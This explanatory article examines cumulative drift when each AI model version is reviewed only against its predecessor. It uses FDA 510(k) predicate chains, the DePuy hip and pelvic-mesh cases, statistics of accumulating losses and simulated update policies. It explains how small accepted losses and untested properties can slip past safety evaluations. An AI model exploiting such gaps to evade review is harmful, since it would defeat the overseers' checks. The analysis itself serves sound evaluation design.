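# Cumulative drift when each AI model version is compared only with its predecessor

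## Reviewing a new version by comparing it with an older one

Cumulative drift is the total difference between the current version of a product and the last version that someone fully assessed. It can build up when reviewers compare each new version only with the one before it and accept a small difference every time. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models release new versions often, and reviewing each one from the beginning would repeat a lot of work, so it is natural to check only what has changed. Medical device regulators in the United States have worked this way since 1976, and much of the vocabulary for discussing the problem comes from them.

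In a full assessment, reviewers judge a model's risks without relying on an earlier model's review. They might test whether the model can help a user break into a computer network, try to get around its safeguards, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In a comparison, reviewers start from an older model and look for differences. The narrowest kind is the predecessor comparison, which covers only the differences between a version and the one released just before it. If the older model was acceptable and the new one doesn't differ from it in any way that matters, the new one is acceptable too. But reviewers need separate evidence that the older model was acceptable, because the comparison doesn't provide it.

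### The 510(k) route for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most moderate-risk medical devices by comparing each one with a device already lawfully on the market, called a predicate. The procedure is called 510(k), after the section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that requires a manufacturer to notify the agency at least 90 days before it puts a new device on sale. In the notification, the manufacturer names the predicate and tries to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it.

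FDA makes the legal finding of substantial equivalence in a fixed order of steps, set out in its *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018). It must first find that the new device has the same intended use, meaning the same general purpose, as the predicate, the older device it is compared with. It then compares their technological characteristics. If these are the same, the new device is substantially equivalent. If they differ significantly, for example in materials, design or energy source, FDA must also find that the differences raise no "different questions of safety and effectiveness" and that the manufacturer's data show the new device to be as safe and effective as the predicate.

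An example in FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) shows how much a new device can differ from its predicate and still pass the test. A manufacturer wants to sell a knee implant with a new coating and names a knee implant with a different coating as the predicate. The coatings differ chemically, so the implants have different technological characteristics. But for either coating, a reviewer would ask whether the body tolerates it and whether it affects how firmly the implant stays in place. Because the questions are the same, the review can go on to the test data.

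A new device can therefore be equivalent to its predicate without being identical to it, and FDA notes that new devices rarely are identical. The balance of benefit and risk can also differ. If a new device carries more risk than its predicate, FDA reviewers may weigh the added risk against the benefit and still find the two equivalent. The margin of a comparison is the largest difference that still counts as no real change. The statute sets no numerical margin for devices, and reviewers decide it case by case.

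Devices that sustain life, or that could pose an unreasonable risk of injury, generally need premarket approval (PMA), which FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes as the agency's most stringent type of application. For this full assessment, the manufacturer submits laboratory studies and clinical investigations, with the study protocols, adverse reactions, device failures and data on individual subjects. FDA then decides whether this evidence shows that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. By contrast, FDA notes that manufacturers do not typically include clinical data in a 510(k).

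The 510(k) route is much cheaper than premarket approval. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists standard fees for the year from October 2026 of $28,653 for a 510(k) and $636,732 for a premarket approval application, about 22 times as much, not counting the cost of clinical studies. Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a regulatory consultancy's summary, gives the agency's fiscal 2025 targets for total time to a decision as 112 days for a 510(k) and 285 for a premarket approval. Manufacturers therefore use the 510(k) route far more often. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* reports 4,151 510(k) submissions in fiscal 2025 and 581 for premarket approval, including supplements to earlier approvals.

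Comparison has benefits besides saving money. If most of a device is unchanged, the evidence on the unchanged part is still good, and reviewers can spend their time on the part where a new fault is most likely. *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (Kessler and Phillips, 2010) contrasts this approach with the European Union's system, in which each product must satisfy a set of essential principles by itself, whatever is already on the market.

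### How a predicate can rest on another predicate

*The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011), a US Institute of Medicine report, shows the difficulty with 510(k) by contrasting it with premarket approval. For premarket approval, FDA must ask whether a device is reasonably safe and effective, but for a 510(k) it asks whether the device is substantially equivalent to its predicate, "some other device whose safety and effectiveness may never have been assessed".

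When Congress created the system in May 1976, many devices were already on sale, and these became the first predicates. None had gone through premarket approval. Kessler and Phillips recount that FDA sorted them into generic types and that panels of independent experts then recommended a level of control for each type, which led to more than 1,700 classification regulations. So FDA has some basis for writing that it relies in part on its own earlier finding of "reasonable assurance" about the predicate. But the experts were judging types of device and the controls each type needed, which is much less than testing each product.

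The 1976 law did not define substantial equivalence, and FDA read the phrase broadly. It cleared new devices by comparison with old ones, then cleared later devices by comparison with those new ones, a practice known as piggybacking. According to the Institute of Medicine committee, FDA feared by 1989 that a court might strike the practice down, and in 1990 Congress added a definition to the statute that gave piggybacking legal support. The federal rule in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *Content and format of a 510(k) summary*) still permits comparison with any device that FDA has found substantially equivalent through the 510(k) process. A series of devices in which FDA cleared each one by comparison with an earlier one is called a predicate chain.

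Chains of comparisons soon became normal. At first manufacturers could compare a new device only with devices from before 1976, but each device FDA cleared could then be used for later comparisons. Manufacturers learned that FDA was more likely to clear a device if they compared it with a recent one of similar use and design. Kessler and Phillips report that by 2010 comparison with a pre-1976 device was unusual. The rules on evidence also encourage manufacturers to choose a similar device, because FDA expects more evidence as the new device differs more from its predicate in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that makes a small change therefore needs little evidence, however much the device already differs from the first one in the chain.

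The Institute of Medicine committee noted several further weaknesses:

- A manufacturer need not choose the best predicate. It may use almost any cleared device that FDA has not removed from the market and no court has found adulterated or misbranded. By FDA's estimate, 29% of cleared devices had never gone on sale or were no longer available, and all of those could still serve.
- FDA's data systems were too poor for anyone to follow a chain back to its start.
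- Between notifications, manufacturers largely decided for themselves whether a change, or a series of changes, was big enough to report. The committee used the word "creep" for the result, in which the device on sale may differ significantly from the device that FDA cleared.

Devices can also improve along a chain, because the procedure doesn't determine whether they get better or worse. A device may be better than its predicate and still count as equivalent to it, and the congressional report on the 1990 law says the standard was expected to "evolve slowly as the prevailing level on the market changes".

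### Versions and lineages of AI models

A developer updating an AI model is much like a manufacturer modifying its own cleared medical device. FDA explains that when a manufacturer does this, reviewers focus on the modifications and on whether the device is still as safe and effective as before.

A model version is one particular release of a model. The sequence of versions that a developer releases in one model family is a lineage, and the versions usually share a brand name and carry rising numbers. The name is a poor guide to how much has changed, since a developer can alter a model at several levels:

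- **Pretraining** is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. After a new pretraining run, the developer has in effect a new model, even if the old name continues.
- **Later training** shapes how the model answers, what it refuses and how well it works through long tasks. Developers use worked examples, people's ratings of answers, and rewards for solved problems.
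- **Tools**, such as web search or the ability to run code, extend what a model can do while its parameters (the numbers set in training) stay as they were.
- **Safeguards** include filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, and limits on who may use the model. A developer can tighten or loosen them without any training.

Two versions with the same parameters can therefore carry different risks, because one has access to a tool or lacks a filter. Comparing only the trained models would not reveal this difference. The developer may also change tools or safeguards after release without changing the version name, which is the AI counterpart of the creep that the Institute of Medicine committee described.

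### A chain and a fixed reference

Suppose a developer releases five versions and reviewers assess version 1 in full. They can review the later versions in two ways. In a chain, they compare each later version with the one just before it, so they compare version 5 only with version 4. With a fixed reference, they compare each later version with version 1, the reference model.

Either way, the reviewers carry out one full assessment and four comparisons, so the two methods may take about the same amount of work. With the fixed reference, version 5 passes if it is within the margin of version 1, which was assessed in full. In the chain, it passes if it is within the margin of version 4, which the reviewers know only to be within the margin of version 3, and so on back to version 1.

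If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. The same does not hold for "not much different from", because four differences that each fall within the margin can together exceed it. A pass at every step directly shows that version 5 is close to version 4 in whatever respects the reviewers tested. To conclude that version 5 is about as safe as version 1, one has to assume that the small differences did not mostly run in the same direction and that the reviewers looked at the same risks each time, and the passes do not establish either assumption.

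One advantage of comparing each version with its predecessor is that the two resemble each other, so the same tests tend to suit both. An older reference may have little in common with a current product. In 2018 FDA proposed steering manufacturers towards more recent predicates because it thought they should compare new devices with modern technology. It also considered publicising devices cleared by comparison with predicates more than ten years old, but set the age criterion aside after public comment. In its draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), FDA reasoned that an older implant may have a long record of safe use, while for a device with software a recent predicate may have better security features. FDA still listed the final guidance as "under construction" in fiscal 2026.

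A device that is not substantially equivalent to any predicate can still reach the market through premarket approval or, if its risk is low enough, through De Novo, a separate route for new types of device. An AI version that had moved too far from its reference model could similarly go to a full assessment.

### Where the device analogy is weak

A fixed reference should be easier to maintain for AI models than for devices, because an AI lineage usually belongs to a single developer, while a predicate chain often runs through several companies. A device manufacturer may compare its product with a competitor's, about which it knows little beyond a public summary. It may also name more than one predicate, so the chain branches when traced back. A developer that owns the whole lineage can keep every earlier version with its test results and run a new test on versions 1 and 5 side by side, so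 it has no excuse for broken records like those the Institute of Medicine committee found at FDA.

AI versions, however, can follow one another within weeks, and a review on the 510(k) timetable of 112 days could still be open when the next version, or the one after it, was ready. Problems also have less time to show up in use before a version becomes the comparator for its successor, whereas a device may have been in use for years when another manufacturer names it as a predicate.

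The most fundamental difference is the purpose of the new version. A 510(k) manufacturer argues that its device does the same job as the predicate, as safely and as well. An AI developer generally releases a new version because it can do more than the last one, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use to hold constant. The greater capability may itself be the source of risk, since a model that is better at writing software may also be better at attacking it. A reviewer who checks only that the new version is no worse than the old one at ordinary tasks would approve it without assessing that risk.

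## What chains of predicates led to in medical devices

The best-known failures among devices that FDA cleared through 510(k) are a metal hip and a mesh for the pelvic floor. In both cases the manufacturers compared a new product with older ones and offered no trial in patients, and both products harmed many people. Critics often tell the two stories as one, about small changes that added up. But a predicate chain can go wrong in three separate ways:

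- Small changes accumulate, so that each device is close to its predicate but the last is far from the first.
- A predicate is unsafe, and a new device that closely matches it is unsafe too. A single comparison is enough for this to happen.
- Nobody ever assessed the first device in the chain, so being close to it proves little.

Comparing a new device with the first one would reveal accumulated changes, but it would not help if the first device was dangerous or untested. A developer that fully assesses the first version of an AI model therefore has a more reliable baseline than these manufacturers had, though later versions can still drift.

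### The DePuy ASR hip

In a total hip replacement, a surgeon replaces the top of the thigh bone with a ball, called the femoral head, on a metal stem, and fits a cup into the pelvis for the ball to turn in. In a metal-on-metal hip, the head and the inside of the cup are both metal. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold a metal-on-metal hip called the ASR XL. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study.

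In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) used FDA documents to trace the predicates of the ASR XL back more than five decades. They found 95 different devices, 52 of them cups or parts of cups. The claims of equivalence ended at three hip implants in use before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a news report from a society of regulatory professionals, quotes their finding that all three were out of use long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery so much more often than with other hip implants.

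DePuy's summaries for the FDA show what changed over the last few links in the predicate chain. They appear in Innolitics' *Pinnacle Metal-on-Metal Acetabular Cup Liners* (2000), DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) and Innolitics' *DePuy ASR XL Modular Acetabular Cup System* (2008).

| FDA clearance | Device | Diameter of femoral head | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | Pinnacle metal liner | 28 mm | Liner of the earlier Ultima cup, adapted to fit a new shell |
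| August 2005 | ASR cup | 39 to 55 mm | One-piece cup in place of a separate liner and shell |
| July 2008 | ASR XL cup | 57 to 63 mm | Larger cups and heads |

DePuy described the 2000 liner as "nearly identical" to its predecessor, and FDA cleared it 28 days after receiving the notification. A 36 mm version (Innolitics, *DePuy Pinnacle Metal-on-Metal Acetabular Cup Liners*) also served as a predicate for the ASR cup. In January 2008 FDA cleared another cup (Innolitics, *DePuy ASR 300 Acetabular Cup System*, 2007), partly by comparison with the 2005 cup. When DePuy applied for the ASR XL, it wrote that "a modification is simply being made to add additional cup sizes". The smallest new head was 2 mm wider than the largest from 2005, the usual gap between sizes.

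In less than eight years, the largest head grew from 28 mm to 63 mm, and no manufacturer ever had to justify the whole increase. Some of the steps were large, though. The 2005 clearance covered a new kind of cup and heads up to 19 mm wider than the larger Pinnacle size. DePuy supported it by naming several predicates, including a metal-on-metal hip from another company, Wright Medical. The ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and head size each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate".

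The warnings came from registries, which record hip replacements and any later operation to replace part of the implant, known as a revision. *Framing the failure of medical implants*, a study of how the British media covered the ASR, dates the first Australian report of high revision rates to 2007, the year before FDA cleared the ASR XL. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients needed a revision within five years, more than four times the figure for hip replacements overall. DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010.

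As the two metal surfaces rubbed together, they released particles of cobalt and chromium that could inflame the tissue around the joint. In *Femoral diameter and stem type are independent risk factors for ARMD*, Reito, Elo and colleagues (2015) followed up 225 operations at one Finnish hospital with ASR XL heads wider than 50 mm. Surgeons had revised 84 of the hips (37%), mostly because of a reaction to metal debris, and the team estimated that 52% would last eight years without revision. The hospital was screening its patients with blood tests and scans, so it probably found failures that others would have missed. Still, the diameter of the head, which had grown along the chain, was one of the independent risk factors for the reaction.

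The ASR XL shows all three faults. Its design had moved far from the 28 mm liner. It also extended a closely similar cup, in a product line with a poor record in Australia. Its chain of predicates began with hips that had never gone through premarket approval and that surgeons had since abandoned.

In this case, the lack of a full assessment mattered more than the choice of predicate. A direct comparison with the 28 mm liner would have shown the change in size, but reviewers would still have had no evidence from patients about either device. Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since the Australian registry showed the higher revision rate after nine months.

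Congress had wanted devices of this kind to get a full assessment. FDA placed metal-on-metal hips in class III, the highest of its three risk classes, for which the law of 1976 required premarket approval. But device types already on sale before the law could keep using 510(k) until FDA issued a rule for each type. In 1990 Congress told FDA to set a schedule for issuing the remaining rules, but in December 2012, 19 types still lacked one, including metal-on-metal hips.

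In May 2011, FDA ordered manufacturers to study the metal-on-metal hips already in patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). FDA now lists these hips under premarket approval, but premarket approval does not guarantee a randomised trial, as Redberg pointed out in a 2013 article from UCSF, her university.

### Transvaginal mesh

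In pelvic organ prolapse, the bladder, womb or bowel drops because the tissue holding it in place has weakened. From the late 1990s, surgeons increasingly repaired it with synthetic mesh inserted through the vagina. The chain of predicates for these mesh products is easier to follow than the one for hip implants, and *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* describes its main links.

The chain of predicates for pelvic mesh begins with Mersilene, a polyester mesh that Ethicon was selling before 1976. Ethicon developed it for hernias, and nobody had tested it in the pelvic floor. In the late 1990s the FDA cleared the ProteGen sling, a support for women with urinary incontinence, by comparison with Mersilene. Manufacturers then used ProteGen as the predicate for later pelvic meshes, so it became known as the "grandfather mesh".

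The FDA had cleared the ProteGen sling without clinical testing, as *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* recounts. The sling came off the market as complications increased, including erosion of the mesh through the vaginal wall, which can lead to infection and chronic pain. The meshes that had relied on ProteGen as their predicate stayed on sale.

The decisive change in this chain, from hernia repair to the pelvic floor, happened in a single link. In its 1999 guidance, the FDA asked manufacturers for a mesh's tensile strength and burst pressure, but not for tests of how it withstood repeated loading. Little was known at the time about the mechanics of the pelvic floor or what would make a good mesh for it. A manufacturer could therefore show that a new mesh was as strong as an old one without showing that either was suitable for the pelvic floor.

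*Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) identified 61 devices in FDA's databases whose clearance ultimately rested on two earlier devices, Mersilene and ProteGen. It found no clinical trial evidence for any of the 61 at the time of clearance. Randomised trials appeared a median of five years later, and in one case after 14 years.

The same paper also covers 119 FDA orders requiring manufacturers to study meshes already on sale. Of these, 79 (66%) ended with the manufacturer taking the product off the market, and 26 (22%) with a change in its stated use. Only seven studies, covering 11 of the orders, were recruiting patients, and none had reported results.

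The trials that did appear had conflicting results. *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants* compares PROSPECT, a British randomised trial, with Cochrane's 2016 review of the published trials. In PROSPECT, women with mesh had about the same quality of life as women who had a conventional repair, but 12% of all complications came from the mesh. The Cochrane review found that prolapse returned less often with mesh. Some women may well have benefited, but when the products went on sale, neither they nor their surgeons could know whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

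FDA moved transvaginal mesh for prolapse into class III, which requires premarket approval, in 2016, and in April 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it. Accumulated small changes explain little of this history. ProteGen was an unsafe predicate, and nobody had assessed Mersilene, the first device in the chain, for the use in question.

### How long the chains are

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced all 77 surgical meshes that FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, including those for hernias. Of the 74 with a named predicate, the typical mesh had only one, but that predicate had a median of 33 earlier devices behind it, spread over about seven generations, and in one case 165. Fifty-two of the 74 could be traced to a product from before 1976, and the other trails stopped at devices for which FDA's website gave no predicate.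 The chains led back to six original meshes, one of which, Mersilene, had 183 descendants.

Zargar and Carr then looked for evidence behind the 11 meshes that had each led to more than 100 later devices. Two were older than the 510(k) system, and FDA had no summary on file for six. For the remaining three, the manufacturers mentioned laboratory tests without full details and presented no clinical data.

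Manufacturers had recalled three of the 400 earlier devices because flaws in design or material caused serious, lasting injuries. The three had been on the market for three to five years by then, long enough for other manufacturers to use them as predicates. Twelve of the 74 new meshes (16%) descended from at least one of the three, and the recalled mesh was on average only three links back. A new mesh may not share its ancestor's flaw, because its manufacturer may have changed the part that failed. Zargar and Carr accept that the inheritance of flaws is hard to measure, but FDA publishes only a device's immediate predicates, so surgeons and patients cannot easily find out that a mesh descends from a recalled one.

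Robles (2021), in *Mapping the Predicate Chain of 510(k) Devices*, did something similar for the 532 orthopaedic devices that FDA cleared in 2020. Robles, a consultant, used a computer program to extract the predicates from FDA's documents. The devices had more than 1,800 direct predicates, or between three and four each. Those predicates had more than 6,100 predicates of their own, and one link further back the count passed 17,000. Because many chains share the same devices, the 17,000 included only about 3,400 different ones.

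Robles also recorded how each predicate reached the market. All the direct predicates came through 510(k). Fewer than 2% of predicates at the second link came through premarket approval, and fewer than 3% at the third. So a reviewer in 2020 who went back three steps looking for a full assessment would have found another comparison on almost every branch.

Incomplete records limit how far back these chains can be traced. Robles identified the direct predicates of 99% of the 532 devices, but he could trace only 34% completely through three links and 9% through four. Records from before 1996 are especially sparse, and in some documents the manufacturer gave only a trade name that could refer to several products.

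Zargar and Carr use the term "predicate creep" for the growth of small differences along a chain, and they give metal-on-metal hips as an example. But both studies count links, and neither measures how much a device differed from the first in its chain. The figures are good evidence that first devices went unassessed and that some predicates were unsafe, but they show only that there were many opportunities for differences to accumulate.

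### The case for 510(k)

Most 510(k) devices are quite unlike metal hips or pelvic meshes. Even among surgical meshes, which have a bad reputation, 397 of the 400 predicates that Zargar and Carr identified had not been recalled for faulty design or material.

Shapiro (2014), a Washington lawyer who specialises in FDA matters, argues in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* that the critics blame 510(k) for the failure of a different plan. In 1976 Congress expected the procedure to play a minor and temporary part. FDA was to write performance standards for moderate-risk devices and put high-risk ones through premarket approval. But sorting the existing types of device into classes took 14 years, FDA wrote hardly any standards, and premarket approval used too many resources to be applied widely. In Shapiro's account, FDA officials made the comparison procedure work, and Congress endorsed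 the result in 1990.

He also defends the chains, because they freed manufacturers from comparing every device with the technology of 1976. The 1990 law also confirmed that FDA may ask for clinical data in a 510(k) when it needs them. On this view, the procedure allowed FDA to require trials for mesh, but FDA decided not to.

Shapiro treats metal-on-metal hips as a leftover from the unfinished work on class III, with no bearing on how well 510(k) works for the moderate-risk devices it is meant for. That is fair for the hips, which by law should eventually have gone through premarket approval. But the argument doesn't apply to transvaginal mesh, which FDA classed as moderate risk until 2016 and which therefore went through the procedure Shapiro defends.

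Both sides rely on recalls, which are a poor measure of safety. Most are voluntary, and some concern packaging or sterilisation, so Zargar and Carr counted only those for flaws in design or material. A manufacturer can also stop selling a product without recalling it, as happened with most of the meshes for which FDA ordered further study. Zargar and Carr note that such withdrawals rarely lead to recalls, so the three recalled meshes are probably an undercount. Raw counts are also of little use for comparing 510(k) with premarket approval, because far more devices come through 510(k).

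### The Institute of Medicine's verdict and FDA's reforms

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to review 510(k) and suggest improvements. In 2011 the committee concluded that a review based on substantial equivalence cannot ensure that devices are safe and effective, and it recommended dropping the procedure. Its objection was about what a comparison can establish, so it would hold even if very few cleared devices had caused harm. Shapiro replied that the system is practical and most devices do well under it, which doesn't really answer the objection. But the committee's argument doesn't include an estimate of how many cleared devices are unsafe, which a regulator would want when deciding whether to pay for thousands of full assessments.

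FDA has kept the procedure but tried to influence which predicates manufacturers choose. The law limits what it can do. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the agency had to clear a device that was equivalent to an eligible predicate, even if the predicate had been recalled. Some members of Congress wanted to close this gap. RAPS reported that the law passed that year did not do so as directly as they had asked, although it gave FDA a faster way to change a device's class.

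The evidence on chains suggests that the ten-year age criterion for predicates that FDA considered in 2018 would have achieved little. The direct predicates of the meshes cleared from 2013 to 2015 had entered the market only 4.5 years earlier on average, and only one of those meshes had a direct predicate from before 1976. The two ASR cups that DePuy named as predicates for the ASR XL were both less than three years old. A recent predicate can be the latest device in a very long chain, and a manufacturer that always picks the newest predicate makes the chain longer each time.

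In its 2023 draft guidance, FDA advised manufacturers to prefer predicates with no unresolved safety problem and no design-related recall. This advice might have drawn attention to the early Australian reports on the ASR, but it would have done less about the three recalled meshes, which could serve as predicates for years before their recall. The guidance would not be binding even in final form. Zargar and Carr propose the simpler step of having FDA publish each device's whole ancestry, so that anyone can see whether it includes a recalled product.

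The Safety and Performance Based Pathway, which FDA opened in 2019, goes further. For certain types of device, FDA publishes performance criteria, and a manufacturer can show that its product meets them instead of testing it side by side with a predicate. The manufacturer still has to name a predicate, but the criteria stay the same from one product to the next, so small losses can't build up unnoticed in anything the criteria measure. FDA can write such criteria only for types of device it understands well, and its record with the performance standards that Congress wanted in 1976 suggests that writing them will be slow.

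## How small accepted differences add up

When each version is compared only with its predecessor, the standard changes with every release. Suppose a version passes if it scores no more than ε points below the previous one on some test. These accepted losses can add up, so n releases after the first, the latest version could score as much as nε points below the original. With a margin of 3 points, scores could fall by 15 points over five releases even though every release passed.

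Reviewers can still infer a limit on the total loss from a series of passes. If none of the five steps lost more than 3 points, the total loss is at most 15. But this limit rises with each release, and after enough releases it is too high to be useful.

### Steps in one direction and steps that cancel

The total change reaches nε only if every release uses the whole margin in the same direction. If each release is equally likely to raise or lower the score by s points, the changes partly cancel. The total after n releases then averages zero, and its typical size (the square root of the average squared total) is s√n. Twelve random changes of half a point typically leave the score about 1.7 points from where it started, while twelve losses of half a point leave it 6 points lower. By chance alone, all twelve changes would be losses in only one lineage out of 4,096.

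Real releases probably combine a small average loss with random movement. If each release loses m points on average, with random variation of about s points, then after n releases the average losses total nm points and the random changes add up to about s√n. The accumulated loss exceeds the random part after (s/m)² releases, which is 25 releases if s is 0.5 and m is 0.1. Before then, readers of the scores could easily mistake a slow decline for noise.

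Whether the small changes go in the same direction depends on why the developer makes them. The metal hips in DePuy's predicate chain grew because the company kept adding larger sizes. An AI developer might try in every release to make its model refuse fewer harmless requests, and each time the model might also answer a few more harmful ones. If the developer checks only that each loss is within the margin, nothing requires it to reverse earlier losses. A developer that worked in every release on refusing harmful requests could instead produce a long run of small gains.

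### Twelve releases on a 1,000-item test

Suppose the first version passes 95% of a 1,000-item safety test. If each later version's true pass rate is half a percentage point lower than its predecessor's, the rate falls to 89% after 12 more releases.

A score on 1,000 items is an estimate of the true pass rate. The usual measure of its uncertainty is the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/N) for a pass rate p on N items. For a pass rate of 95% on 1,000 items, this is about 0.7 points. The difference between two such scores includes the uncertainty of both, so its standard error is about 1 point. The first loss of 0.5 points is therefore about half a standard error. Later losses are slightly harder to detect because scores further from 100% vary more.

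Suppose reviewers investigate a drop only if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. They would notice the first step only about 13% of the time and raise a false alarm over an unchanged version 5% of the time.

By the twelfth release, the total loss against version 1 is 6 points. The standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so the loss is about five standard errors, and reviewers who compared the two versions directly would almost certainly see it. If they compared every release with version 1, they would be more likely than not to notice a loss by the fourth.

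| Comparison | True loss | Standard error of the difference | Loss in standard errors | Items needed for an 80% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 with version 1 | 0.5 points | 1.0 point | 0.5 | about 25,000 |
| Latest version with version 1 | 6 points | 1.2 points | 5 | about 250 |

These figures treat the two scores as independent. If both versions answer the same items, reviewers can learn more by comparing the answers item by item. Suppose the new version fails five items that the old one passed, with no changes the other way. By chance, all five changes would be losses only once in 32 times, so reviewers have reason to look closer. But if the new version fails 30 items that the old one passed and passes 25 that the old one failed, the net loss is the same 0.5 points, and chance could easily explain it.

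Reviewers can also put the burden of proof on the developer. In a non-inferiority test, they assume the new version is worse by at least the margin and approve it only if the data make this implausible. Finding no significant drop is not enough, because a test with too few items can miss a real one. With a margin of 3 points and 1,000 items, the first of the twelve releases would pass about four times in five.

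Larger tests reduce the noise that can hide a small loss, but they don't solve the problem, because the margin still permits that loss. With a million items, reviewers could measure each 0.5-point loss almost exactly and would find it well within the margin of 3. All twelve releases would pass, and the total loss would be 6 points, twice the margin.

Reviewers could instead shrink the margin. To keep the total loss over 12 releases within 3 points, they could allow only 0.25 points per release. But the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of items, so a margin 12 times smaller needs a test 144 times larger. To give an unchanged version an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need about 650 items with a margin of 3 points and about 94,000 with a margin of 0.25. Few safety tests are that long, and a developer planning more releases would need an even smaller margin.

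### Properties that no comparison measures

The example so far has assumed that the test measures the property that is getting worse. If no test covers a property, the margin for it is effectively unlimited. Suppose reviewers test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but not whether it gives in when a user insists on something false. The model could start giving in much more often in one release, or slightly more often in each of twelve, and it would pass every comparison. Comparing it with version 1 on the same tests would not reveal the change. Keeping version 1 helps only once somebody has thought of the property, so that the developer can test both versions for it.

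A test can also cover a property but fail to tell good versions from bad ones. Drug-trial statisticians call the ability to tell good from bad assay sensitivity. *Through the looking glass*, a 2011 review of non-inferiority trials, explains that a trial without it will probably fail if the goal is to show that a new drug is better, but may succeed if the goal is to show that the drug is no worse, because the trial can't detect a difference between the two treatments. An AI test so easy that every version gets a perfect score has the same fault.

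Careless testing also makes it easier to pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, a 2020 article, considers patients who end up taking the other group's treatment, which makes the two groups more alike. If 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse treatment can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%. Similarly, if testers made only a half-hearted attempt to bring out a dangerous ability in an AI model, a version that had the ability could look much like one that lacked it.

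### Simulated updates to a medical AI

Until 2019, FDA had approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. That year the agency suggested that a manufacturer could agree in advance on the kinds of change it would make and on a protocol for checking them, then release updates without further review. FDA did not specify what the protocol should contain. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) compared several possibilities by simulating a developer that keeps updating a diagnostic model.

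At each step in the simulations, the developer proposes a new model and data on new patients arrive. An automatic policy then decides whether the new model replaces the one in use. Each model predicts whether a patient has a condition. The simulations measure its performance by sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it correctly flags, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears.

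An update from an old model to a new one is acceptable if it meets two requirements:

- On every measure, the new model scores no more than ε below the old one.
- On at least one measure, the new model scores higher than the old one.

Feng and colleagues set ε at 0.05 (5 percentage points) for both measures. The rule rejects a model that is slightly worse at everything, so it looks safer than a plain margin. But a developer can get round the requirement to improve by accepting a loss on one measure for a gain on the other.

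One test used a series of proposed models that slowly got worse. Each lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other, with the measures swapping roles each time. Every step is acceptable, but after two steps the model is 0.0125 worse on both measures, because each has lost 0.025 and gained 0.0125.

The team compared six policies, running each simulation 50 times:

- **Fixed** keeps the first model and approves no updates.
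- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Reset** compares each proposal with the last approved model.
- **Baseline** compares each proposal with the first model.
- **BAC** (short for "bad approval count") compares each proposal with all the models approved so far and limits the expected number of mistakes.
- **BABR** ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") makes the same comparisons but allows more mistakes when the models are improving.

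Reset compares each model version with its predecessor. Under both Reset and Baseline, each test has at most a 5% chance of accepting an unacceptable update. The table gives specificity, then sensitivity, for the model in use at the end of two of the simulations.

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.787 / 0.788 | 0.697 / 0.697 |
| Blind | no better than guessing | 0.712 / 0.711 |
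| Reset | 0.719 / 0.715 | 0.801 / 0.801 |
| Baseline | 0.778 / 0.779 | 0.749 / 0.749 |
| BAC | 0.781 / 0.778 | 0.799 / 0.799 |
| BABR | 0.782 / 0.777 | 0.799 / 0.799 |

When the proposals slowly got worse, comparing each one with the last approved model let both measures fall by about 0.07, more than the 0.05 margin applied at every step. This policy approved almost ten models on average, counting the first. The policy of comparing each proposal with the first model approved about two and lost about 0.01. It rejects any proposal that is worse than the first model on both measures, however little the proposal differs from the model in use.

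Statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials. Feng and colleagues designed the proposals to provoke it, so the result doesn't show how often it would happen in practice. But they give ordinary reasons why a developer might keep proposing worse models. It might want a simpler or cheaper product that uses fewer inputs, or it might repeatedly tune its models too closely to the training data.

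### When comparison with the first model does worse

In the second simulation, the proposed models improved for the first 15 time points, then alternated between getting worse for ten and improving for ten until time point 100. Feng and colleagues consider this more realistic, since a manufacturer is unlikely to submit only bad changes.

This time Reset did better than Baseline. Reset, which compares each proposal with the last approved model, ended at 0.801 on both measures, while Baseline, which compares each proposal with the first model, ended at 0.749. The first model scored only 0.697, so after the early improvements almost any proposal could beat it. Baseline approved about 43 models in each run, including many that were clearly worse than the one they replaced. Its results rose and fell with the proposals, much as if there had been no review. Its specificity averaged 0.765 over the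 whole run, compared with 0.762 for approving everything and 0.790 for Reset.

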